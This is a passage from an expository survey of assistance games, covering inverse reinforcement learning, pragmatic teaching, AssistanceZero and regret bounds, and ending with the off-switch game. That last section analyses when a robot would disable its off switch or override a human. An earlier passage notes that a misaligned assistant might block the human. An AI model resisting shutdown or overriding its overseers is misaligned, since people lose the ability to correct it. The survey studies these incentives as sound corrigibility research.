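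The robot has no reason to change its responses. If it sees one of each, it now infers that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, where the mean is still ½, and two staples are even stronger evidence for making staples than before. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify it as the optimal one. The gain over 69 is zero at θ = 41/92, rises linearly to 5 as θ approaches ½, and falls back to zero at 51/92. The area of that triangle is ½ × 10/92 × 5, or about 0.27, so teaching brings the total to about 69.27. If the robot could read θ directly, the total would be only 69.28.

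The gain is small because only about one person in nine has a θ in the middle range. More importantly, the expert's policy is not part of any equilibrium, because when the robot best-responds to an expert, the human's best response is to stop behaving like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that IRL rests on.

### The same game with the code reversed

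Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not work out what happens if the players adopt the opposite code, but this is easy to calculate from their numbers. Suppose the robot takes two paperclips to mean "I want staples" and two staples to mean "I want paperclips", and responds to two staples by making 90 paperclips.

A human who wants staples now has to make paperclips. Making paperclips gives her a total of 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ, making staples gives her 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ, and making one of each still gives her 51. She therefore makes paperclips if θ is below 39/88, one of each if θ is between 39/88 and 49/88, and staples if θ is above 49/88. Given this behaviour, two paperclips indicate a low θ, so the robot is right to respond with staples, and each policy is a best response to the other.

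Without the middle option, the total would average 90 − 88 × ¼ = 68. The middle option adds the area of a triangle with height 5 and base 10/88, which is about 0.28, so this equilibrium is worth about 68.28. The backward code lowers the pair's total by about one unit, because she keeps making the items she values less. The loss is far larger if she teaches in the natural code and the robot reads it in reverse. The expected total is then about 24.8, less than half of the 51.5 they would get if the robot ignored her and made 50 of each.

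Unlike in the game with the two drink buttons, the robot cannot ignore the human in equilibrium here. If it did, she would make whichever items she valued more, and the robot would then gain by paying attention. Her actions carry some information because the items she makes have value to her. That value also limits the reversed code, which is an equilibrium only because her two items are worth so little compared with the robot's 90. If she could make more than 90 herself, she would make the kind she wanted however the robot interpreted it, and the reversed reading would no longer be a best response.

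When every signal gives the human the same reward, nothing comparable fixes what each signal means. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game with two types of people who agree about everything except lava, which one type likes exactly as much as the other dislikes it. The human first demonstrates a route in an area without lava, where several routes are equally good. If she picks one of them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess later, which is a poor equilibrium like the one with random button presses. If each type took its own route, the robot would learn her type without her losing any reward. But there are two equally good ways to assign routes to types, and a robot that assumes the wrong one will always mistake one type for the other.

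### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with a program in the human's place. The program steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then starts again from a random square and steers itself. A square's reward depends on how close it is to 3 or 10 known landmarks. Each landmark has a weight between −1 and 1, and these weights make up θ, which the robot infers with a standard IRL method.

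An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. An instructive demonstrator scores a path τ by

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each landmark, and φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see from someone with that θ. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty, with weight η, for a path that would mislead the robot. In the example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this demonstrator visits both good areas.

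They drew 500 sets of weights at random and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. They also measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how far the behaviour each would produce differed. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages:

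| | Expert | Instructive |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret, 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in inferred rewards, 3 features | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Error in inferred rewards, 10 features | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Although the robot's estimate of the rewards hardly improved with 10 features, its regret fell by almost three quarters. One path can reveal enough of the ten weights for the robot to act well, even if it cannot reveal them all.

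A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when it expected a moderately noisy human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and a robot that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that share the same best path. In the office-supplies game, likewise, a perfect expert makes two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.4, so the action does not show which value is correct. If the robot instead expects the human to choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the option's value, the probability of making two staples is 0.61 at θ = 0.1 and 0.40 at θ = 0.4, so seeing two staples is evidence that she strongly prefers staples.

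### A noisy teacher and a robot that expects to be taught

The optimal pair assumes a perfectly rational human who has coordinated with the robot in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces her with a model from cognitive science. This human is *pedagogic*, meaning she considers what the robot will learn from her actions, but she also makes mistakes. The robot is *pragmatic*, meaning it interprets her actions as those of someone who knows it is learning.

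Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the highest total reward the pair can expect from state s, when the robot's belief is b and the players choose a_H and a_R. The human sees the robot's action and then chooses hers with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how rational she is. If one action's Q is 1 higher than another's, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it at β = 1 and about 148 times as likely at β = 5. The robot multiplies its belief in each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have done what she did, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then picks the action with the highest expected Q.

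The definition is circular because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it. The right interpretation depends on who would choose that action, which depends on the action's value. An equilibrium is a fixed point, where her choices and the robot's interpretation are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find one by working backwards from the end of the task.

In one example, a human wants soup, but her kitchen robot believes she wants salad. Salad needs spinach and soup doesn't. She does nothing for a turn. The example compares two robots that interpret the same human actions differently. A literal robot, which assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, fails to infer that she wants soup, and the meal goes wrong. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. Suppose it initially gave soup a probability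 of 0.2, and people wait with probability 0.9 if they want soup and 0.1 if they want salad. After she waits, the probability of soup rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for an expert human and a literal robot. At β = 1, when the human acts almost at random, the rates were 29% and 24%, respectively. These calculations assume that the human behaves exactly as modeled.

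Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed point may not be unique, since a reversed code can also work. They expect people to settle on the obvious code because it stands out. They take this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who called such solutions *focal points*.

### When the human is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can go wrong if the human is just getting on with her task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare that mistake with the opposite one, in which a literal robot watches a human who is teaching. Let h₀ be a literal human, who ignores what the robot might learn, and r₀ the robot's best response to her. Let h₁ be a teaching human, who does at least as well against r₀ as h₀ does, and r₁ the pragmatic robot, which best-responds to h₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

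U(h₁, r₁) ≥ U(h₁, r₀) ≥ U(h₀, r₀) ≥ U(h₀, r₁).

The first step holds because r₁ is the best response to h₁, the second because h₁ improves on h₀ against r₀, and the third because r₀ is the best response to h₀. So in any common-payoff game, a literal robot paired with a human who teaches does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with a human who doesn't.

In the office-supplies game the two robots respond identically, so the mistake is harmless, but it matters in a variant of an example from Milli and Dragan. A robot watches a human walk past a lawn and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The prior probability that it is allowed is one half. If it is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teaching human always takes the grass. If it isn't, both keep to the pavement. The robot can then act on a guess, worth 1 if right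 and 0 if wrong, or ask the human, which is worth 0.9. When the human takes the pavement, the literal robot gives "not allowed" a probability of 2/3, so it asks. The pragmatic robot is certain that walking on the grass is not allowed, so it doesn't ask.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Teaching human** | 0.95 | 1 |
| **Literal human** | 0.925 | 0.75 |

Which robot to build depends on both the ranking and the fraction of people who teach. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is better on average if more than 7/9 of people teach.

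Milli and Dragan then used human data that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty participants moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants just played for points. Others knew that a learner would see their moves and that they would also earn the learner's points. Milli and Dragan gave the moves to a literal and a pragmatic robot and counted how often each identified the right reward function.

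As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. This raises doubts about the pragmatic approach, because it used an established model of teaching, with settings chosen to match these demonstrations.

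One reason may be that people told to teach don't always do so. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown ways in which people depart from the model.

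Letting the robot allow for both kinds of behaviour made no difference on the real data, though it would work perfectly in the lawn example. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. In their illustration, a model that matches the observed behaviour exactly assigns the true preferences a joint probability of 0.125 across nine observations, while a less accurate model assigns them 0.148. The less accurate model does better there because the robot's prior is also wrong. The prior treats two types of people as equally common when one is twice as common as the other, and the model's error happens to compensate.

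Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give the most direct reply in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, arguing that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In their example, the human and the robot each add one block to a tower. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal human who wants A plays side, and one who wants B plays either with equal probability. If the robot's prior for A is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). This is less than one half whenever b is below 1/3, so the literal robot builds B. It also builds B if she plays top, so a human who wants A cannot get it. A pragmatic robot expects a human who wants B to play top, takes side to mean A, and builds whichever shape she signals. They also prove that one round of this reasoning reaches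 an optimal equilibrium whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

But the objection still holds for average payoffs. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1. If b is 0.2 and the human doesn't teach, the literal robot averages 1.6, because it always builds B and four people in five want B. The pragmatic robot averages only 1.2, because it misreads half of those who want B. The literal robot is therefore right more often about people who don't teach, but anyone can direct the pragmatic robot once she knows how it interprets her actions, which makes it more attractive the longer she works with it.

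A robot could also try to learn which kind of partner it has. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models built block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. One speaker left out only what the context supplied. When the other left something out, the obvious guess was wrong in 8 of 12 cases. The models gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question, so asking was worthwhile only if a guess had less than a 75% chance of being right. The best policy was never to ask the first speaker and always to ask the second.

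None of the models came close to it. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions, Claude asked the first 8.5 and the second 9.5, and GPT asked almost none of either. But when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence instead, GPT and Gemini gave their guesses clearly lower ratings with the second speaker. They had detected the difference between the speakers but did not use it to decide when to ask.

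Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the robot simple and helping the human to teach. In simulated cooking tasks, Hadfield-Menell found that human-robot pairs made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught, averaged over robots trained on different assumptions about her. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and 40% if she was noisy. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a similar pattern for artificial teachers and learners with few demonstrations. With a literal learner, a score that combines inferring the goal with reaching it rose from 0.15 to 0.31 when the demonstrator taught. The score rose to 0.62 when the learner was pragmatic as well.

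Real people can learn to behave more as a robot expects, at least for a while. In the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared pairs of behaviours so that a system could learn a reward from their choices. After they were trained in the preference model that the system assumed, their choices fit it more closely. But when they had to apply the training in a new domain, their choices no longer followed the model, possibly because the task was too tiring.

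## Learning to assist: how a pair reaches a good equilibrium

We can work out the optimal pair of strategies for the office-supplies game on paper, but we can't program the human to follow hers. She and the robot have to reach that pair separately, each adjusting to what the other does.

The simplest method is for the human and robot to take turns best-responding to each other's current policy, starting with the robot. Because they share a payoff, no step can lower it, and once neither can raise it alone, they are at an equilibrium. In the office-supplies game, an expert human and a robot that best-responds to her start with a payoff of 69. Her next adjustment raises it to 69.27, where it stays. But a pair that starts with the reversed code never leaves it, so the starting point determines which equilibrium they reach.

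Even one of these steps is difficult in a realistic task, because the robot needs a good idea of the human's policy and then has to calculate a best response to it while unsure what she wants.

### A shortcut for small games

The imaginary coordinator in the office-supplies game had to search through a huge number of rules for the human's behaviour. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that avoids listing them. It works backwards from the end of the task, so at each point it already has the robot's planned response to every human action. Because the human knows θ, the algorithm can calculate what each action would be worth to her, assume that she takes the best one, and discard every other rule.

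Suppose θ has ten possible values in the office-supplies game. The robot has three possible responses to each of the human's three actions, which makes 3³ = 27 plans. For each plan and each θ, the algorithm compares the totals for the human's three actions, so it calculates 27 × 10 × 3 = 810 numbers. The human has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules for choosing an action based on θ, so checking every plan with every rule would require checking 27 × 59,049, or about 1.6 million, pairs. The algorithm still finds the optimum because the human's policy in the optimal pair is a best response to the robot's.

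In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works when the human makes mistakes, provided that the probability of each action she might take depends only on how much her actions are worth given the robot's plan.

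### Building a house without the blueprint

The task in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far more than the six recipes above. It is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. A human and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cubes, and only the human can see the blueprint of the house she wants. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

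Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and train the assistant to best-respond to it. This problem is easier than the one Malik and colleagues solved, because the human's policy no longer depends on the robot's plan. But the resulting pair may not be in equilibrium, because nothing ensures that the human model is also a best response to the assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used trial-and-error learning algorithm, and got an assistant that built 0% of the house. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An untrained assistant that is right one time in ten loses 0.8 per block on average, so it soon learns to build nothing and then gets no practice at building well. The best of many variants built 7%, but it rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which makes the assistant misaligned. They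 warn that such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a system that mastered Go and chess by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, but an assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to estimate four things from everything that has happened so far:

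- which type of block belongs at each location in the finished house;
- what the human will do next;
- which assistant actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come.

To choose an action, the system simulates many futures. It tries an assistant action, draws a human action from its predictions, and scores the result by averaging over the houses that are still possible. It then updates its estimates as if the human had taken that action. Suppose the network gives stone a probability of 0.4 at some location. Placing stone there is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant should do something else. If the human then puts stone on both sides and the probability rises to 0.9, placing stone is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The simulations include such updates, so they can show when it is better to wait for more evidence.

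Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant with a simulated human on houses not seen in training. The human alone completed 71% of the house with 200 actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80%, the human needed only 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. The assistant did equally well with its simulations switched off after training, so the network had learned to make good choices directly. A version without memory contributed nothing, as one would expect, since the clues are in the human's earlier actions.

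### Which human to train against

The realism of the human model limits how useful the assistant can be. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half of the sessions, and compared several kinds of model with these builders. The table shows how much of the house the models and the people had finished when working alone.

| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
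|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that maximises reward | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded people | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The planner builds far faster than people do and predicts their individual actions badly. Pure imitation predicts actions well, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind people's pace. The combination, which plans ahead but favours moves that people tend to make, comes close to people in both pace and individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tested it with the others. The assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst.

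They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained with methods like those commonly used for language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed, and acted only on high-confidence predictions, like a code-completion tool. The second was the same model, further trained to imitate the experienced human assistant. The simulated human, now the combined model, needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero. The first two assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, and AssistanceZero built 26%.

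The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, which could practise in simulation, while the imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The comparison also leaves out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train the model further. Laidlaw and colleagues considered this hard to apply because people can't easily rate how helpful a single action is, such as one step to the left.

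Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but a best response should look like this when one removed block is strong evidence about the rest of the blueprint.

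### Goals in ordinary language

A network can estimate a probability for each location in a house because the house is a grid of blocks, but the things someone might mean by "prepare an omelet for breakfast" don't form a grid. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing methods for assistance games, including the two above, cannot handle such goals. Their system, REVOIR, also uses a fixed model of the user. It has a language model propose a few things the user might want, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

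Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A correct result is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 and asking first has a value of 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong result, and doing so also subtracts 0.1, the expected value of acting at once rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and asking wastes the user's time. This holds only if the wrong action does no lasting harm.

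In tests with ambiguous factual questions and a small language model, REVOIR was the only method that asked for less clarification overall when users could correct its answers. In household tasks with hidden preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. All the users were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real users as an important next step.

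### A guarantee when both players learn

In all these systems only the assistant learns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human learn too, in a game of T rounds. In each round she sees θ, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees.

*Assistance regret* is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have earned, minus the total the players actually earned. If the best pair would have earned 90 over 100 rounds and the players earned 60, their regret is 30. The main theorems use a more lenient version that compares the players' total with only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's. In this example that is 56.9, which the players exceeded.

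Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a learning algorithm for each player and prove that this lenient regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would.

The missing 37% reflects how hard it is to choose the assistant's policy. The policy is like a menu that assigns a response to each human action, and a human who knows the menu picks the action that best suits her current θ. With ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10¹⁰ menus. To avoid searching through them, the algorithm first solves an easier problem in which each action can bring a mixture of responses. It then randomly draws one response for each action from that action's mixture.

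Suppose the human wants coffee, and coffee makes up 1/k of the mixture for each of k actions. In the easier problem, she counts as fully served because the fractions add up to 1. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one action brings coffee is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This chance is 0.75 for two actions and about 0.65 for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e.

### Why nobody can promise more

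Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP. Few computer scientists expect RP = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be solved by a fast randomised algorithm.

The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a given collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. In the corresponding assistance game, each element is a θ, each set is a response that satisfies every θ in it, and the human has k signals that have no value in themselves. The best menu then consists of the k sets that together cover the most elements. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the maximum coverage is NP-hard, so the same limit applies to assistance.

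For example, suppose a robot can fetch one of three toolboxes for six equally common jobs. Box A serves jobs 1 to 3, box B jobs 4 to 6, and box C jobs 2 to 5. The human can send one of two signals. If the signals stand for A and B, every job gets the right tools. But a pair that starts with the most useful single box will pick C, and adding A or B then serves only one more job. Say the first signal brings C and the second brings A, and the human sends the second for jobs 1 and 6 and the first for the rest. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, though it serves only five of the six jobs.

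A game this small can be solved by checking every menu, and the problem becomes hard only as the game grows. The difficulty would remain even if a single planner controlled both players and knew how common each θ was, so it does not come from poor communication. Since the optimal pair is also the best equilibrium, finding the best equilibrium is just as hard.

The limit applies to the worst case, and many games are easier. When every goal can have its own signal without any loss of reward, an exact method by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac runs in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

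### A steady human and an adaptive assistant

A good menu is useful only if both players follow it. In the algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human keeps a plan for both players, revises it as she learns which θs occur, and plays her own half. The assistant never sees the plan, but it learns from the rewards which response works best after each of her actions. Whenever she changes the plan, some of what it has learned becomes outdated.

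The total regret is therefore at most the regret of her plan plus the assistant's loss while catching up, apart from a small allowance for bad luck. The assistant's loss grows roughly as √(pT), where p is the number of times she changes the plan. If she changed it every round, p would equal T and the loss would grow as fast as T, making the guarantee useless. Her algorithm changes the plan about √T times, so this loss grows roughly as √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). This is why she should change her plan rarely, while the assistant should keep trying alternatives and give less weight to old experience.

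A shared code makes catching up much faster. Before the game, the players agree on a random sequence of human actions as an alert, and on a way to encode any assistant policy in human actions. When the human changes the plan, she plays the alert and then the encoded new policy for the assistant. With ten actions for each player and 10,000 rounds, the alert takes 8 rounds and the policy 10. The chance that the alert occurs by accident during the game is at most one in 10,000.

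With the code, regret grows roughly as √T, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no algorithms can achieve a substantially better rate. Making the game 16 times as long cuts the bound on the average shortfall by half without the code and by three quarters with it.

Both rates describe the very long run. With ten actions for each player, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound without a code is about 100/T^(1/4) per round after T rounds, which reaches 0.1 only after a trillion rounds. With the code, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 4 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say their bounds may overstate the effect of having many actions, so real learners might be much faster. But the theorems do not show that a person and an assistant would settle into a good pattern within a lifetime.

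### Can we assume the human's half?

The guarantee also requires the sequence of θs to be settled before the game starts, so the human's wishes may change but not in reaction to the players' behaviour. Suppose there are ten preferences and nine signals, and the players earn 1 when the assistant identifies the preference. The best fixed pair earns at least 0.9 per round. An adversary who chose each preference after studying the players' past behaviour could hold them to 0.5, which is less than 63% of 0.9. Even without an adversary, an assistant can influence people's tastes, for instance by recommending music, and the proof does not cover that.

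The assistant must also see the true reward after each round, unlike the robot in the original assistance game. Outside a simulation, the nearest equivalent is a rating from a person, who can be mistaken or misled.

The most demanding requirement is that the human follows her algorithm. Under the theorem, the assistant can use any method that adapts quickly enough, but the human has to keep solving a large optimisation problem and act on the result, which nobody does.

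A weaker assumption is that the human eventually finds a best response. The argument is that if the robot keeps to a fixed policy, she faces an ordinary learning problem, and many learning methods find the best policy given enough time. An older objection is that this assumes away most of the difficulty, because cooperating with people would be comparatively easy if their behaviour reliably revealed their goals. People make systematic errors, and a robot that doesn't know which ones cannot tell an error from a preference.

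The studies with real people largely support the objection. Reward-maximising models predicted the Minecraft players badly and produced the worst assistants. Some of the people in Milli and Dragan's analysis did not teach as the model predicted, even when told to teach. Malik and colleagues saw signs that people teach a robot through their actions, but they call their pilot study "very preliminary".

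But the same evidence suggests that an assistant can be useful even when the human doesn't best-respond. AssistanceZero helped its 16 participants because its model of them was realistic, and 18 recorded sessions were enough to build that model. This is a more modest achievement than reaching the best equilibrium, and the human expert's higher rating suggests that the assistant could have done better.

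Each participant built only one house with the assistant, so the study was too short to show whether people learn to make better use of one. Researchers could test this by leaving the assistant unchanged for many sessions and measuring how close people come to the best response. If people stopped improving well short of it, the assistant would have to allow for their errors.

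## The off-switch game

An assistant that allows for people's errors will sometimes have reason to overrule them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduce this problem to a single decision, whether a robot lets a human switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent her because, as Stuart Russell, one of the researchers, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The researchers ask whether a robot that maximises the human's payoff, but is unsure what she wants, would leave the switch alone.

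### The incentive to wait

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- *Act*: it carries out the action without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch first. Both players get U.
- *Wait*: it tells her its plan and lets her decide. Both get U if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.
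- *Switch itself off*: both get 0.

The off-switch game is a small assistance game in which U is the reward parameter. Waiting is an example of *deference*, the robot's choice to let the human decide whether an action goes ahead.

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U, and let E stand for the average over the robot's belief. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

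Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so

Δ = min{E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U]}.

The first term is the advantage of waiting over acting, which comes from the actions the human stops. The second is the advantage of waiting over switching off, which comes from the actions she allows.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Only negative values of U contribute to the first term, where the minus sign makes them positive, and only positive values contribute to the second. Neither term can be negative, so neither can Δ. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both terms are above zero, and waiting is strictly better than either alternative. Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and L the probability that it is bad times its average harm.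 With a rational human, Δ is the smaller of G and L.

For example, suppose a robot could move the human to an earlier flight. The robot thinks the change is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, because she may have a meeting that morning.

| Robot's move | Good (0.6) | Bad (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

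Here G is 6 and L is 8, so Δ is 6.

Waiting is valuable because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that waiting for a random event is never better than the better of acting and switching off.

It is an equilibrium for the robot to wait and the human to allow only good actions, and no other pair of policies does better. But there is also a bad Nash equilibrium, in which the robot switches itself off and the human's policy is to allow everything. Her policy doesn't affect the payoffs because the robot never waits for her decision, and the robot would get −2 if it did wait. Both players get 0 instead of 6. Working backwards excludes this equilibrium, as it did in the delegation game.

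The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the average value of the action moves away from zero. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, Δ is 0.83. Doubling the standard deviation raises Δ to 3.96, while doubling the mean instead lowers it to 0.08. A robot that knows too little cannot pick good actions to propose, so making it as uncertain as possible to strengthen the incentive can leave the human worse off. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and the loss from inflating that uncertainty grew with the number of actions to choose from.

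### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

G(1 − e) − Le = 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e.

At e = 0.1, waiting is worth 4.6, so the robot still waits. Above e = 3/7 (about 43%), waiting is worth less than 0 and the robot switches itself off. In general, the robot waits as long as e is below min(G, L)/(G + L).

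This threshold is zero for a robot that is certain the action is good, because L is then zero. If the action is certain to be worth 10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10(1 − e), so the robot will not wait for a human who sometimes errs. If the human never errs, acting and waiting are equally good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right to override the human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

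They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more errors. With β = 5, she allows the flight change with probability 0.88 if it is good and 0.02 if it is bad, so waiting is worth about 5.1. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C),

where π′ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. The first is what it gains because she doesn't, and this gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain and her choices depend more strongly on U.

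Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow the human's two kinds of mistake to have different rates. If she blocks a good action with probability e₁ and allows a bad one with probability e₂, waiting for her decision on the flight is worth 6(1 − e₁) − 8e₂. Waiting is still worth 3 if she blocks half of the good actions and never allows a bad one, but it is worth −2, the same as having no switch, if she allows every action. Wängberg and colleagues conclude that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the human's two error rates.

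These five numbers are enough only if her errors are unrelated to the size of the benefit or harm. Suppose a bad flight change is equally likely to be worth −4 or −36, which still averages −20. She allows the mild harm with probability 0.4, never allows the severe one and never blocks a good change. On average she allows bad changes with probability 0.2, so the formula gives the value of waiting as 6 − 8 × 0.2 = 4.4. The correct value is 6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 5.68. If people are more careful when the stakes are high, the formula underestimates the value of asking them.

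Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, raise a different objection, that Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as trying to minimise her own payoff, which is not how people make mistakes. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options, picking the wrong one is the same as minimising the payoff. Their more important objection is that the robot in this model never learns anything about the human's preferences.

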